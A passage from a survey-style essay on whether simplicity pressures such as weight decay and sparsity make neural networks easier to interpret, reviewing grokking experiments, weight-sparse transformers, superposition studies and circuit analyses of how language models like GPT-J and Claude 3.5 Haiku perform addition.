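Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem because their task supplied a basis. They applied the Fourier transform across the 113 input numbers, not across the 128 coordinates of the embedding. Rotating those coordinates doesn't change the total strength of each frequency, so the key frequencies would have stood out whatever the rotation. Nanda and colleagues did need the input numbers in a suitable order, as the multiplication networks show.

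Training doesn't always leave the coordinates arbitrary, though. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-weight model and found that in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extremely large values. If the network had no preferred coordinates, large features should have been spread over many of them. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They tentatively attributed the large values to the optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If we rotate the weights, train the network and rotate them back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

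The choice of optimiser may therefore affect readability even when it has little effect on accuracy. But preferred coordinates are not necessarily meaningful. Elhage and colleagues do not say what the extreme coordinates represent. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the original, so its performance did not depend on the preferred coordinates.

### Why weight decay favours low rank

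Weight decay can also help a reader by reducing the number of directions that matter. In a transformer's attention heads, some pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that weight decay on both matrices amounts to a different penalty on their product, one that favors low rank.

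Any block of weights works like a set of channels. Each channel reads its input along one direction, multiplies it by a strength, and writes the result along another direction. These strengths are the block's singular values, and the number that are nonzero is its rank.

Suppose a channel's strength s is the product of a weight a in the first block and a weight b in the second. The penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a and b both equal √s, and its value is then s. The equivalent statement for whole blocks A and B is

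½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ

The two sides are equal wherever training with this penalty converges. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of gradient descent, the gap between them shrinks exponentially fast long before convergence. A penalty on the squared weights therefore amounts to a penalty on the plain sum of the channel strengths.

A penalty on squares pushes less and less as a weight approaches zero, whereas a penalty on a plain sum keeps pushing just as hard. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the result for a simple linear network. If fitting the data requires a channel of strength s, a network with a single block of weights learns s/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. A network with two blocks learns s − λ, or nothing if s is smaller than λ. The table shows the result for λ = 0.4.

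| Strength in the data | Learned by one block | Learned by a product of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |

The single block keeps all three channels, while the product drops the weakest. The same effect explains why the model Boursier and colleagues trained on a 20 × 20 table ended with only three patterns.

The effect also appears in language models. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and found that stronger weight decay on the attention weights sharply lowered the rank of these products. The models predicted best with a moderate weight decay of about 0.1 on those weights. They also found that the two sides of the inequality were almost equal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

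A reader can use a low rank to find which part of the space to study, but not to decide how to divide it up. If two channels have equal strength, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane describe them equally well. Even when the strengths differ, the channels may not match the features a person would recognise, because channels are perpendicular by definition and those features may not be. The numbers passing between the two blocks have no natural axes either, since applying the same rotation to both blocks doesn't change their product or their norms.

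### Storing more features than there is room for

Networks can also save space by giving several features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superposition from rotation. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to two features, but the features still have perpendicular directions, so a reader who finds the right rotation can separate them. When a layer has more features than neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

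Their smallest example stores two features in one number, h, which is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is present, and 0 if neither or both are present. A later layer can recover the features from the sign of h, and it makes a mistake only when both are present. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, both are present on 0.25% of inputs.

This code works well when features are rare, but the best linear formula for either feature explains only half of its variation, no matter how rare the features are. Someone who used a linear test could therefore conclude that the network barely represented a feature that it could recover almost perfectly. Penalizing weight norm doesn't discourage the code either, because the two weights that store the features, 1 and −1, have the same sum of squares as two weights of 1 that store them separately.

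The modulo 113 network had little need for superposition because its five key frequencies take up only ten of the 128 directions in its embedding. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand words and word fragments with a few thousand numbers at most.

They also tested how weight decay affects superposition, using small networks that compressed 1,000 features into 10 to 100 numbers and then reconstructed them. With strong weight decay, a network kept only about as many features as it had numbers, and dropped the rarer ones. When the researchers replaced weight decay with a rule that pulled each feature's weights toward a standard size, the network kept nearly all the features, but they overlapped. In these small networks, weight decay therefore reduced overlap by discarding features.

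Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in the output weights of four families of open language models, but did not determine why. They suggest that encouraging superposition could make models more efficient. If that is right, developers may have to choose between efficiency and representations that people can easily read.

The features in these small networks occurred independently, but words in real text tend to occur in groups. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Overlap can be useful here because a network can use one word to help reconstruct another. For example, the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely.

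This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues estimate that keeping the words apart requires a squared norm roughly equal to the number of words, while using their shared patterns requires one roughly equal to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, keeping them apart requires a squared norm about ten times larger. Weight decay therefore encouraged overlap between related words. These words formed clusters by topic, and the months of the year formed a circle. These shapes are easy to recognise, but the overlap may make it harder to isolate what the network stores about any one word.

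*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports similar packing in networks that learned several tasks at once. Their solutions occupied about 4.3 directions in weight space when weight decay was at least 0.5, and about 6.3 when it was 0.3.

These findings are compatible because weight decay can both reduce the number of features a network keeps and make related features share directions. Whether this helps someone trying to read the weights depends on the features and on what that person wants to know.

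A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. According to Shi and colleagues, random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and penalties that favour sparsity can preserve that overlap.

### Short programs can be obscure

People often call an algorithm simple when a short program can carry it out, but weight norm does not measure program length. A hundred weights of 1 and a hundred weights that are each 1 or −1 at random both have a norm of 10, but we can describe the first set in a few words, while the second requires a list of a hundred signs. A single weight of 20 has twice that norm and a shorter description than either set.

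Grokking does not guarantee that a network has a short description, either. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which networks that grokked were not necessarily more compressible than networks that learned steadily.

Even if training did find short programs, they might be hard to understand. For example, we can test whether a positive whole number is a power of two by checking that it and the number below it have no 1 in the same place in binary. The number 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111, so 8 passes. The number 12 is 1100 and 11 is 1011, which both start with 1, so 12 fails. This test takes one short line of code, but most people would find it easier to follow a longer program that keeps dividing the number by two.

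The shortest possible program for a task looks almost random, because any substantial pattern in its text would let someone shorten it further. Readable programs contain a lot that the computer doesn't need, such as meaningful names and separate steps for separate ideas. Shortening a program helps the reader at first by removing clutter, but eventually it removes the structure that made the program understandable.

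Explanations have a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders balance accuracy against compactness, and Greenspan and colleagues leave open how much this favours efficient descriptions over faithful ones.

### Programs that hide how they work

Programmers sometimes obfuscate software, which means rewriting it to be hard to understand without changing what it does. Someone could do the same to the modulo 113 network by rotating its residual stream, shuffling its neurons and adding many pairs of neurons that cancel each other out. The network would still give the same answers, but a reader would have much more to work out.

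Cryptographers have designed much stronger methods, which rely on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. One goal is to disguise programs so well that, given two programs of the same size that always give the same answers, there is no practical way to tell which one a disguised version came from, even if one is tidy and the other is a mess.

Obfuscation shows that a program can be hard to read even when it computes something simple. It does not show that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks. Nobody chooses the weights to hide how they work, and strong obfuscation makes programs much larger, which weight decay would tend to oppose. Rotation and superposition are more realistic obstacles, because a network can have either without a larger weight norm.

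## Comparisons: does stronger simplicity pressure make networks easier to read?

Rotation and superposition could make a simple network hard to read, but only experiments can show how much they matter in practice. Several studies have varied the simplicity pressure on a network, or its path through training, and then examined its internals. Some looked for waves, others counted how many weights could be deleted, and only a few investigated what the network's parts did.

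### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Most research on grokking compares a network before and after it generalises, which can't show whether grokking itself affects what the network learns. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned the same task steadily.

They trained networks with one layer of neurons to add modulo 113, using 70% of the pairs. Like Liu and colleagues, they varied only the size of the random starting weights. When the weights started above about 0.4 times a standard size, the networks grokked, meaning that the delay before they generalised was longer than the time they took to fit their training examples. Below that size, the networks learned steadily.

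To compare the results, the researchers measured how far each neuron's weights were concentrated on a few waves. After a Fourier transform, they squared the strength of each wave component in a neuron's weights and divided by the total of the squares. This gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The inverse participation ratio is the sum of the squared shares:

ratio = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

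| Where the neuron's squared strength lies | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All in one component | 1 |
| Half in the cosine and half in the sine of one frequency | 0.5 |
| 90% in one frequency and 10% in another, each split equally between cosine and sine | 0.41 |
| Split equally between the cosines and sines of two frequencies | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly over 113 components | 0.009 |

A wave usually needs both a cosine and a sine, so a clean neuron should have a ratio of about 0.5. The average ratio was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones. The ratio can't distinguish the cosine and sine of one frequency from the cosines of two different frequencies, but plots of the weights showed that most neurons used a single frequency.

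Networks can therefore learn Fourier features without grokking. Nanda and colleagues had already found the same algorithm in networks that generalised immediately, but those networks had more training data than the ones that grokked. Manning-Coe and colleagues kept the data the same for both kinds of network.

Their second task was to judge whether a 16 × 16 grid of magnets, each pointing up or down, was in an ordered or disordered phase. Both kinds of network learned to track the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. The grokked networks were slightly messier, because in three runs many neurons followed the overall direction of the magnets instead. Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest avoiding grokking if such results hold generally, since it takes longer and brought no benefit on either task.

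Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, changed the path in another way, by adding normalisation layers at different places in a transformer that adds modulo 113. Of the four main versions, the one that normalised the input to the neurons generalised fastest, and the one without normalisation generalised slowest. All four ended with periodic patterns in the embedding. This agrees with the results for starting weights, although the embedding covers only the first step of the algorithm.

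### Networks that can lose most of their weights

Manning-Coe and colleagues also tested how many weights each network could do without. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, a few at a time, and recorded test accuracy after each step. They define compressibility as 1/(1 − a), where a is the average accuracy over all amounts of deletion. For example, if accuracy stays at 100% until 80% of the weights are deleted and then drops to zero, a is 0.8 and compressibility is 5.

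Steadily trained networks that started with smaller weights could have more of their weights removed, but starting size made no clear difference among the grokked networks. The effect in the steadily trained networks disappeared when the researchers used batches of 200 examples instead of 64.

The most extreme case came from a tenfold increase in weight decay. A network needed about 32% of its weights to keep 95% accuracy when its starting weights were twice the standard size, and only 5% when they were the standard size. But the average inverse participation ratio fell almost tenfold, and Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that the Fourier representation was breaking down. The network was close to failing, since networks with 30% more weight decay did not learn the task.

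The average counts every neuron equally, however small its weights, so this result may not show that strong pressure toward simplicity makes a network less readable. When a network can lose 95% of its weights, many of its neurons may be close to zero, and what remains of them could be noise. A neuron with random weights scores only about 0.02. If a tenth of the neurons kept a clean wave and scored 0.5 while the rest were noise, the average would be about 0.07, even though every neuron that mattered was as readable as before.

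In Wang and colleagues' experiments on noisy training answers, weight decay shrank most neurons almost to zero. Manning-Coe and colleagues do not report whether this happened in their compressed networks. Measuring only the neurons that remain after deletion would be one way to find out. Until someone does that, the result shows that the average neuron no longer looked like a wave, but not that the network had become unreadable. Even if the waves disappeared, the network could have used another structure that nobody has looked for.

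But compressibility and clean waves are clearly different. During ordinary training on addition, compressibility peaked shortly after the network generalised, then declined as the waves became cleaner. One likely reason is that the researchers measured compressibility by deleting ordinary weights, while the waves look sparse only after a Fourier transform.

A more general measure of compressibility has a similar limitation. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates how short a program could generate a network's weights. The method rounds the weights, writes them in binary and divides the digits into small blocks. It then looks up how often very simple simulated computers produce each block, since common outputs tend to have short programs. By this estimate, weights become simpler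 as networks learn and more complex as they overfit, and the change follows the delayed improvement in grokking. But Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that if the blocks don't expose a pattern, the method can't easily distinguish complex weights from weights whose structure is hidden. A low score is evidence that some pattern exists, but it doesn't identify the pattern.

### An algorithm that doesn't fit in one matrix

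In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) tested a version of the idea that one can study a network one block of weights at a time and keep only the strongest patterns in each. The test used transformers that learned addition, multiplication and x² + y² at once, all modulo 97. The tasks shared the middle layers but had separate output weights. Xu trained three sizes of network at five strengths of weight decay, and all fifteen networks grokked.

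For each block in the middle layers, Xu calculated the change from the random starting weights to the trained ones, kept only the 64 strongest channels of that change, and measured accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks, where guessing would score about 1%.

| Network size | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.5 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315,000 weights | 67% | 21% | 3.5% |
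| 580,000 weights | 87% | 29% | 3.3% |
| 2.2 million weights | 74% | 19% | 8.2% |

The complete networks scored about 98% or more. In the two smaller networks, 64 channels is half the maximum, so the half that Xu discarded was essential even though it looked minor. It mattered more under stronger weight decay.

In contrast, Xu rebuilt nearly the whole network from a few directions taken from the path the weights followed during training. With five directions, accuracy was between 93% and 99%. Each direction specifies a coordinated change to every weight in the middle layers. Removing any one of the most important directions ruined performance on all three tasks. Xu concludes that the algorithm lies in how the blocks work together rather than in any one block.

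This supports reading connected blocks together, as Nanda and colleagues did when they followed waves from the embedding to the logits. But five directions are not a short explanation, because each one contains a number for every weight it changes. It is also not very surprising that they nearly reach the finished network, since they come from a path that ends there.

The result for single blocks may also have a simpler cause. Xu analysed the change in the weights instead of the final weights, and the change includes the removal of the random starting values. For example, a block might start with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and end with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The final block has rank 1 because its rows are the same, but the change has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and rank 2. In Xu's networks, weight decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights to almost nothing by the end. Keeping only some channels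 of the change would therefore leave part of the random start in place. This leftover noise would do more damage under strong weight decay if the final weights were smaller, which could explain the trend in the table.

Repeating the test on the final weights would help to settle this. So would using a Fourier transform, since Xu tested only low-rank descriptions. A description can be both low-rank and Fourier-based, as in the modulo 113 network, where ten wave directions described the weights between neurons and logits almost exactly.

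Xu did find some order within the networks. Removing the ten directions that mattered most for any one task barely affected the other two. For addition, this cut accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two tasks fell by less than 1 point. The computations were therefore separable, even though every block contributed to all three tasks.

### Memorised examples can form a simple pattern

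These comparisons look for structure in networks that have learned a rule, but an older experiment found structure in networks that had only memorised. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained toy networks to compress lists of features into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They limited the data, whereas earlier work at Anthropic had given such networks unlimited data and found that they stored features in superposition.

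With a small training set, the networks stored individual examples this way instead of features. When a network had only two numbers to store them in, the examples were spaced evenly around a centre, like the corners of a polygon. The networks stored features when the training set was large. Between these sizes, test performance got worse before it improved, a pattern called double descent.

According to Anthropic's summary, memorised examples are ideal for superposition because only one occurs at a time, so they can't interfere with each other. A LessWrong discussion of the paper describes the result as overfitting that looks messy at first but turns out to be simple and clean. The discussion also mentions an extension by Adam Jermyn, in which some examples were repeated and a network stored both single examples and general features.

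So a network can be readable without having learned a general rule. Varma and colleagues could not explain how their networks memorised, but the toy networks suggest that at least some memorising solutions have a structure that someone could find. However, a toy network with two internal numbers is easy to plot, and memorised answers in a larger network may not be as clear.

### Trimming a circuit that already works

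In the usual account of grokking, a penalty helps by removing a memorising solution. A penalty can also shrink a general circuit that already gives the right answers, as *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) reports for a network that calculates shortest paths.

The standard method for this task is the Bellman-Ford algorithm. It keeps an estimate of every place's distance from the start and repeatedly updates each estimate using the place's neighbours. If a place is joined by a 6-mile road to a neighbour 4 miles from the start, and by a 2-mile road to another neighbour 9 miles from the start, its new estimate is 10 miles, because the route through the second neighbour is 11. Each of the network's two layers corresponds to one round of updates.

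He, Jenne and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the weights' absolute values) on a few maps with at most six places, and tested it on maps with up to 200. It generalised after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as it fitted the training maps, so it did not grok. The researchers then searched the finished network for the connections that mattered, and found that a circuit of just 10 of the 18,240 weights performed the whole computation. Nerem and colleagues had already shown in theory that this was the smallest possible circuit.

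The ten weights had a test error of 0.0545 by themselves, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without them, the error rose to about 21,871. But they did not work by themselves until around epoch 3,000. At epoch 1,000 the network already had a working but much larger circuit, which the penalty gradually trimmed. The early circuit needed the extra connections, so they were not leftover memorisation. In another version of the experiment, the smallest circuit took around 18,000 epochs to appear.

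This is good evidence that training longer under a sparsity penalty can leave less for a person to read, even after accuracy stops improving. But the task suits the penalty, because its best solution has very few nonzero weights, unlike a solution made of waves.

The small circuit also helped expose a likely weakness that testing had missed. The researchers trained a network to report both how far away a place was and whether it was reachable, and it got every reachability answer right on the test maps. Its circuit showed that it judged reachability by multiplying its distance estimate by −0.29 and adding 2.65, without searching for a route. A network like this would presumably go wrong on a place that was reachable but very far away.

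### Language models with few connections

The clearest attempt to make a language model readable through simplicity pressure comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each block and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four internal values to be nonzero at once.

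To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss while holding the rest of the model's internal values at their averages. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

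The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new errors is much stronger evidence of understanding than just finding a small circuit.

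Even so, the researchers studied only three circuits in this much detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Circuits for harder tasks still contained parts with several functions. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of these models remain unexplained.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero produced smaller circuits but also made the models worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger and so harder to read. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from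 the Inside* still described it as difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Small circuits can mislead

A smaller circuit may still be an incorrect explanation. Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third, only two sparse models did.

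But the method for finding circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task. Drori searched for a circuit that would output "is" after sentences about male characters and "when" after sentences about female characters. The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. In other circuits, some parts played a different role than they did in the full model. Some circuits failed on a type of sentence that the full model got right 81% of the time.

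Drori attributes these problems to the search and says they do not show whether sparse training itself is promising. But they weaken the 16-fold comparison, because a search that can create a circuit by deleting the right parts may find circuits that don't reflect what the model does. The prediction about long lists is better supported, since Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the full model.

In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time instead of searching for circuits. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then checked, on new text, whether restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage, and whether restoring it everywhere else failed to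 do so. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that reliably passed.

| Model | Weights explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design. The gap between them is large, but most of the nonzero weights in every model remained unexplained. A rule for when a weight matters also explains little about how that weight works with the other weights.

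Forcing most neurons to be inactive can also make a network easier to read. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer respond at a time. For a sample of 100 neurons, a language model described what each one responded to, then used the description to predict its activity on new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored only 66.7%, so the extra neurons explain little of the difference.

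Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. That would be a modest increase if it held for larger models. They also found circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but they tested these circuits by setting all the other neurons to zero, so Drori's concern may apply.

Dense models may be easier to read than their poor scores suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do.

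### Which kinds of pressure help a reader

The best evidence that simplicity pressure makes networks easier to read comes from limiting the number of connections or active neurons. In small language models, these limits made parts easier to describe on new text than parts of dense models with equal loss or the same design. Penalizing the absolute values of weights can also help when the task has a solution with few nonzero weights, as in the shortest-path network.

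The evidence that weight decay makes networks easier to read is much weaker. It seems to have contributed to the clean frequencies in the modulo 113 network, and networks that combined shuffles were easier to explain when their norms were smaller. But networks trained with stronger weight decay had less concentrated neurons in one of these studies and blocks that were harder to simplify in another. Both of these last results could have other explanations.

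## Observations of language models

Developers normally train language models on ordinary text, without any rule meant to make the resulting network readable. To test whether these models still learn compact algorithms, researchers have often studied arithmetic, because the answers are easy to check and the results can be compared with the modulo 113 network. The comparison is imperfect because language models add ordinary numbers, which don't wrap around at 113, and sums make up only a small part of their training text.

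### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign of Fourier features in a language model, GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. They trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as requests such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

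They used the logit lens to see how the answer develops. This method multiplies the internal numbers at an intermediate layer by the model's output weights, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

A Fourier transform across the candidate answers revealed two kinds of wave in the logits. Long waves raise the logits of all the numbers near the right answer. Short waves, which repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers, raise the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the wave's period. For 15 + 93, long waves might raise the logits of everything from about 100 to 116, while the wave with period 10 raises those of 98, 108 and 118, so 108 is the only number raised by both.

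Zhou and colleagues then removed each kind of wave from the outputs of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both. They counted a wave as short if it repeated at least once every 10.4 numbers. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Where they removed the waves | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neuron layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
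| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without long waves in the neuron layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. This is good evidence that the model uses the waves, but it doesn't show how the model calculates the answer's waves from those of the two inputs.

The short waves came from the original training on text. When the researchers trained the same design only on sums, starting from random weights, the model reached 94.4% accuracy but had no strong short waves, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained this way, but it reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it a pre-trained model's embedding and kept that embedding fixed.

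This is almost the reverse of modular addition, where training on the task alone produced waves. Here it led to a less tidy and less accurate solution. The useful waves presumably reflect how people write numbers, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at other models' wrong answers. These were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and in every case for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weaker evidence of waves, because someone who adds on paper and forgets to carry a 1 is also off by a multiple of 10.

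### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, without training them further. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They propose that each model stores a number as nine quantities: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four waves, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle stretched along a straight line is a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows.

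| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The shorter waves make small errors easier to correct, because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the wave with period 10 but only 3.6 degrees apart on the wave with period 100. With perfect precision, the wave with period 100 would make the other three unnecessary. None of the four waves can separate 95 from 195, so the straight-line part of the helix is needed to tell them apart.

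To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark transplanted internal values from one run into another. For example, they could give the model 12 + 59 and replace the values at the position of 12 with those from a run on 36 + 59. If the transplanted values encode 36, the logit for 95 should rise. The table gives the average rise at the most influential layer.

| Values they inserted | Rise in the logit |
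|---|---|
| The real values | 8.34 |
| A fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The strongest directions of variation, with no assumed shape | 6.13 |
| A fitted polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real values. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. But the helix did worse than the strongest directions when GPT-J had to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0. GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have other structure that matters for those tasks.

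Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the helix through the model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. Neuron layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. With only 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest held at their average values, GPT-J completed 80% of the test sums. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

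They could not isolate the calculation that turns the two input helices into the helix for the sum. This is a large gap, because the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or another algorithm could have the same waves before and after that step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a very different conclusion. It argues that the models combine many narrow rules, which it calls a bag of heuristics, rather than following a single algorithm or looking up memorised sums.

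The main example is 226 − 68 in Llama3-8B. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when an input or the answer falls within some other range. Each raises the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the largest.

The researchers first found the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, which preserved 96% of the correct answer's relative logit when everything else stayed at its average. The researchers then selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule.

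The 96% applies to whole layers and attention heads, before anyone had labelled a neuron. The 91% is the share of neurons whose strongest responses met a threshold of only 60% overlap with a rule's predictions. Neither percentage is the share of arithmetic that the rules explain.

Deleting neurons was a better test of the rules. When the researchers deleted all the neurons for one rule, accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29% on problems to which the rule applied and by less on other problems. Deleting the neurons for all the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules. So the labels identify neurons that matter for particular sums. Replacing the neurons with idealised rules, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with waves, would be a stricter test.

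The rules may also explain why the model makes mistakes. When it answered wrongly, its neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. More rules applied on average in these cases than when it answered correctly, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected too few to apply.

### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude

In a third approach, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The second network has 30 million features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. This pressure toward simplicity acts on the network used to explain the language model and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

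Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 by two main routes. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses their last digits, and includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature supports answers ending in 5, and the closest such number to 92 is 95.

The model needs an intermediate feature because a single step can't detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5 and no other pairs. Suppose a feature adds an amount that depends on the first number to an amount that depends on the second, and becomes active if the total is positive. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same sum as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, although their answers are 4 and 6. Features for particular pairs of digits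 provide the intermediate step.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the routes by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the answer's approximate size. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The two routes are clearly separate, even if the explanation does not predict every digit.

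The digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that it was active while Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When they swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence of a general component, because Haiku uses the same feature for sums that do not appear in the text.

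Asking Haiku how it adds could not replace tracing, because its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which does not match the routes that the researchers found.

### Do the accounts conflict?

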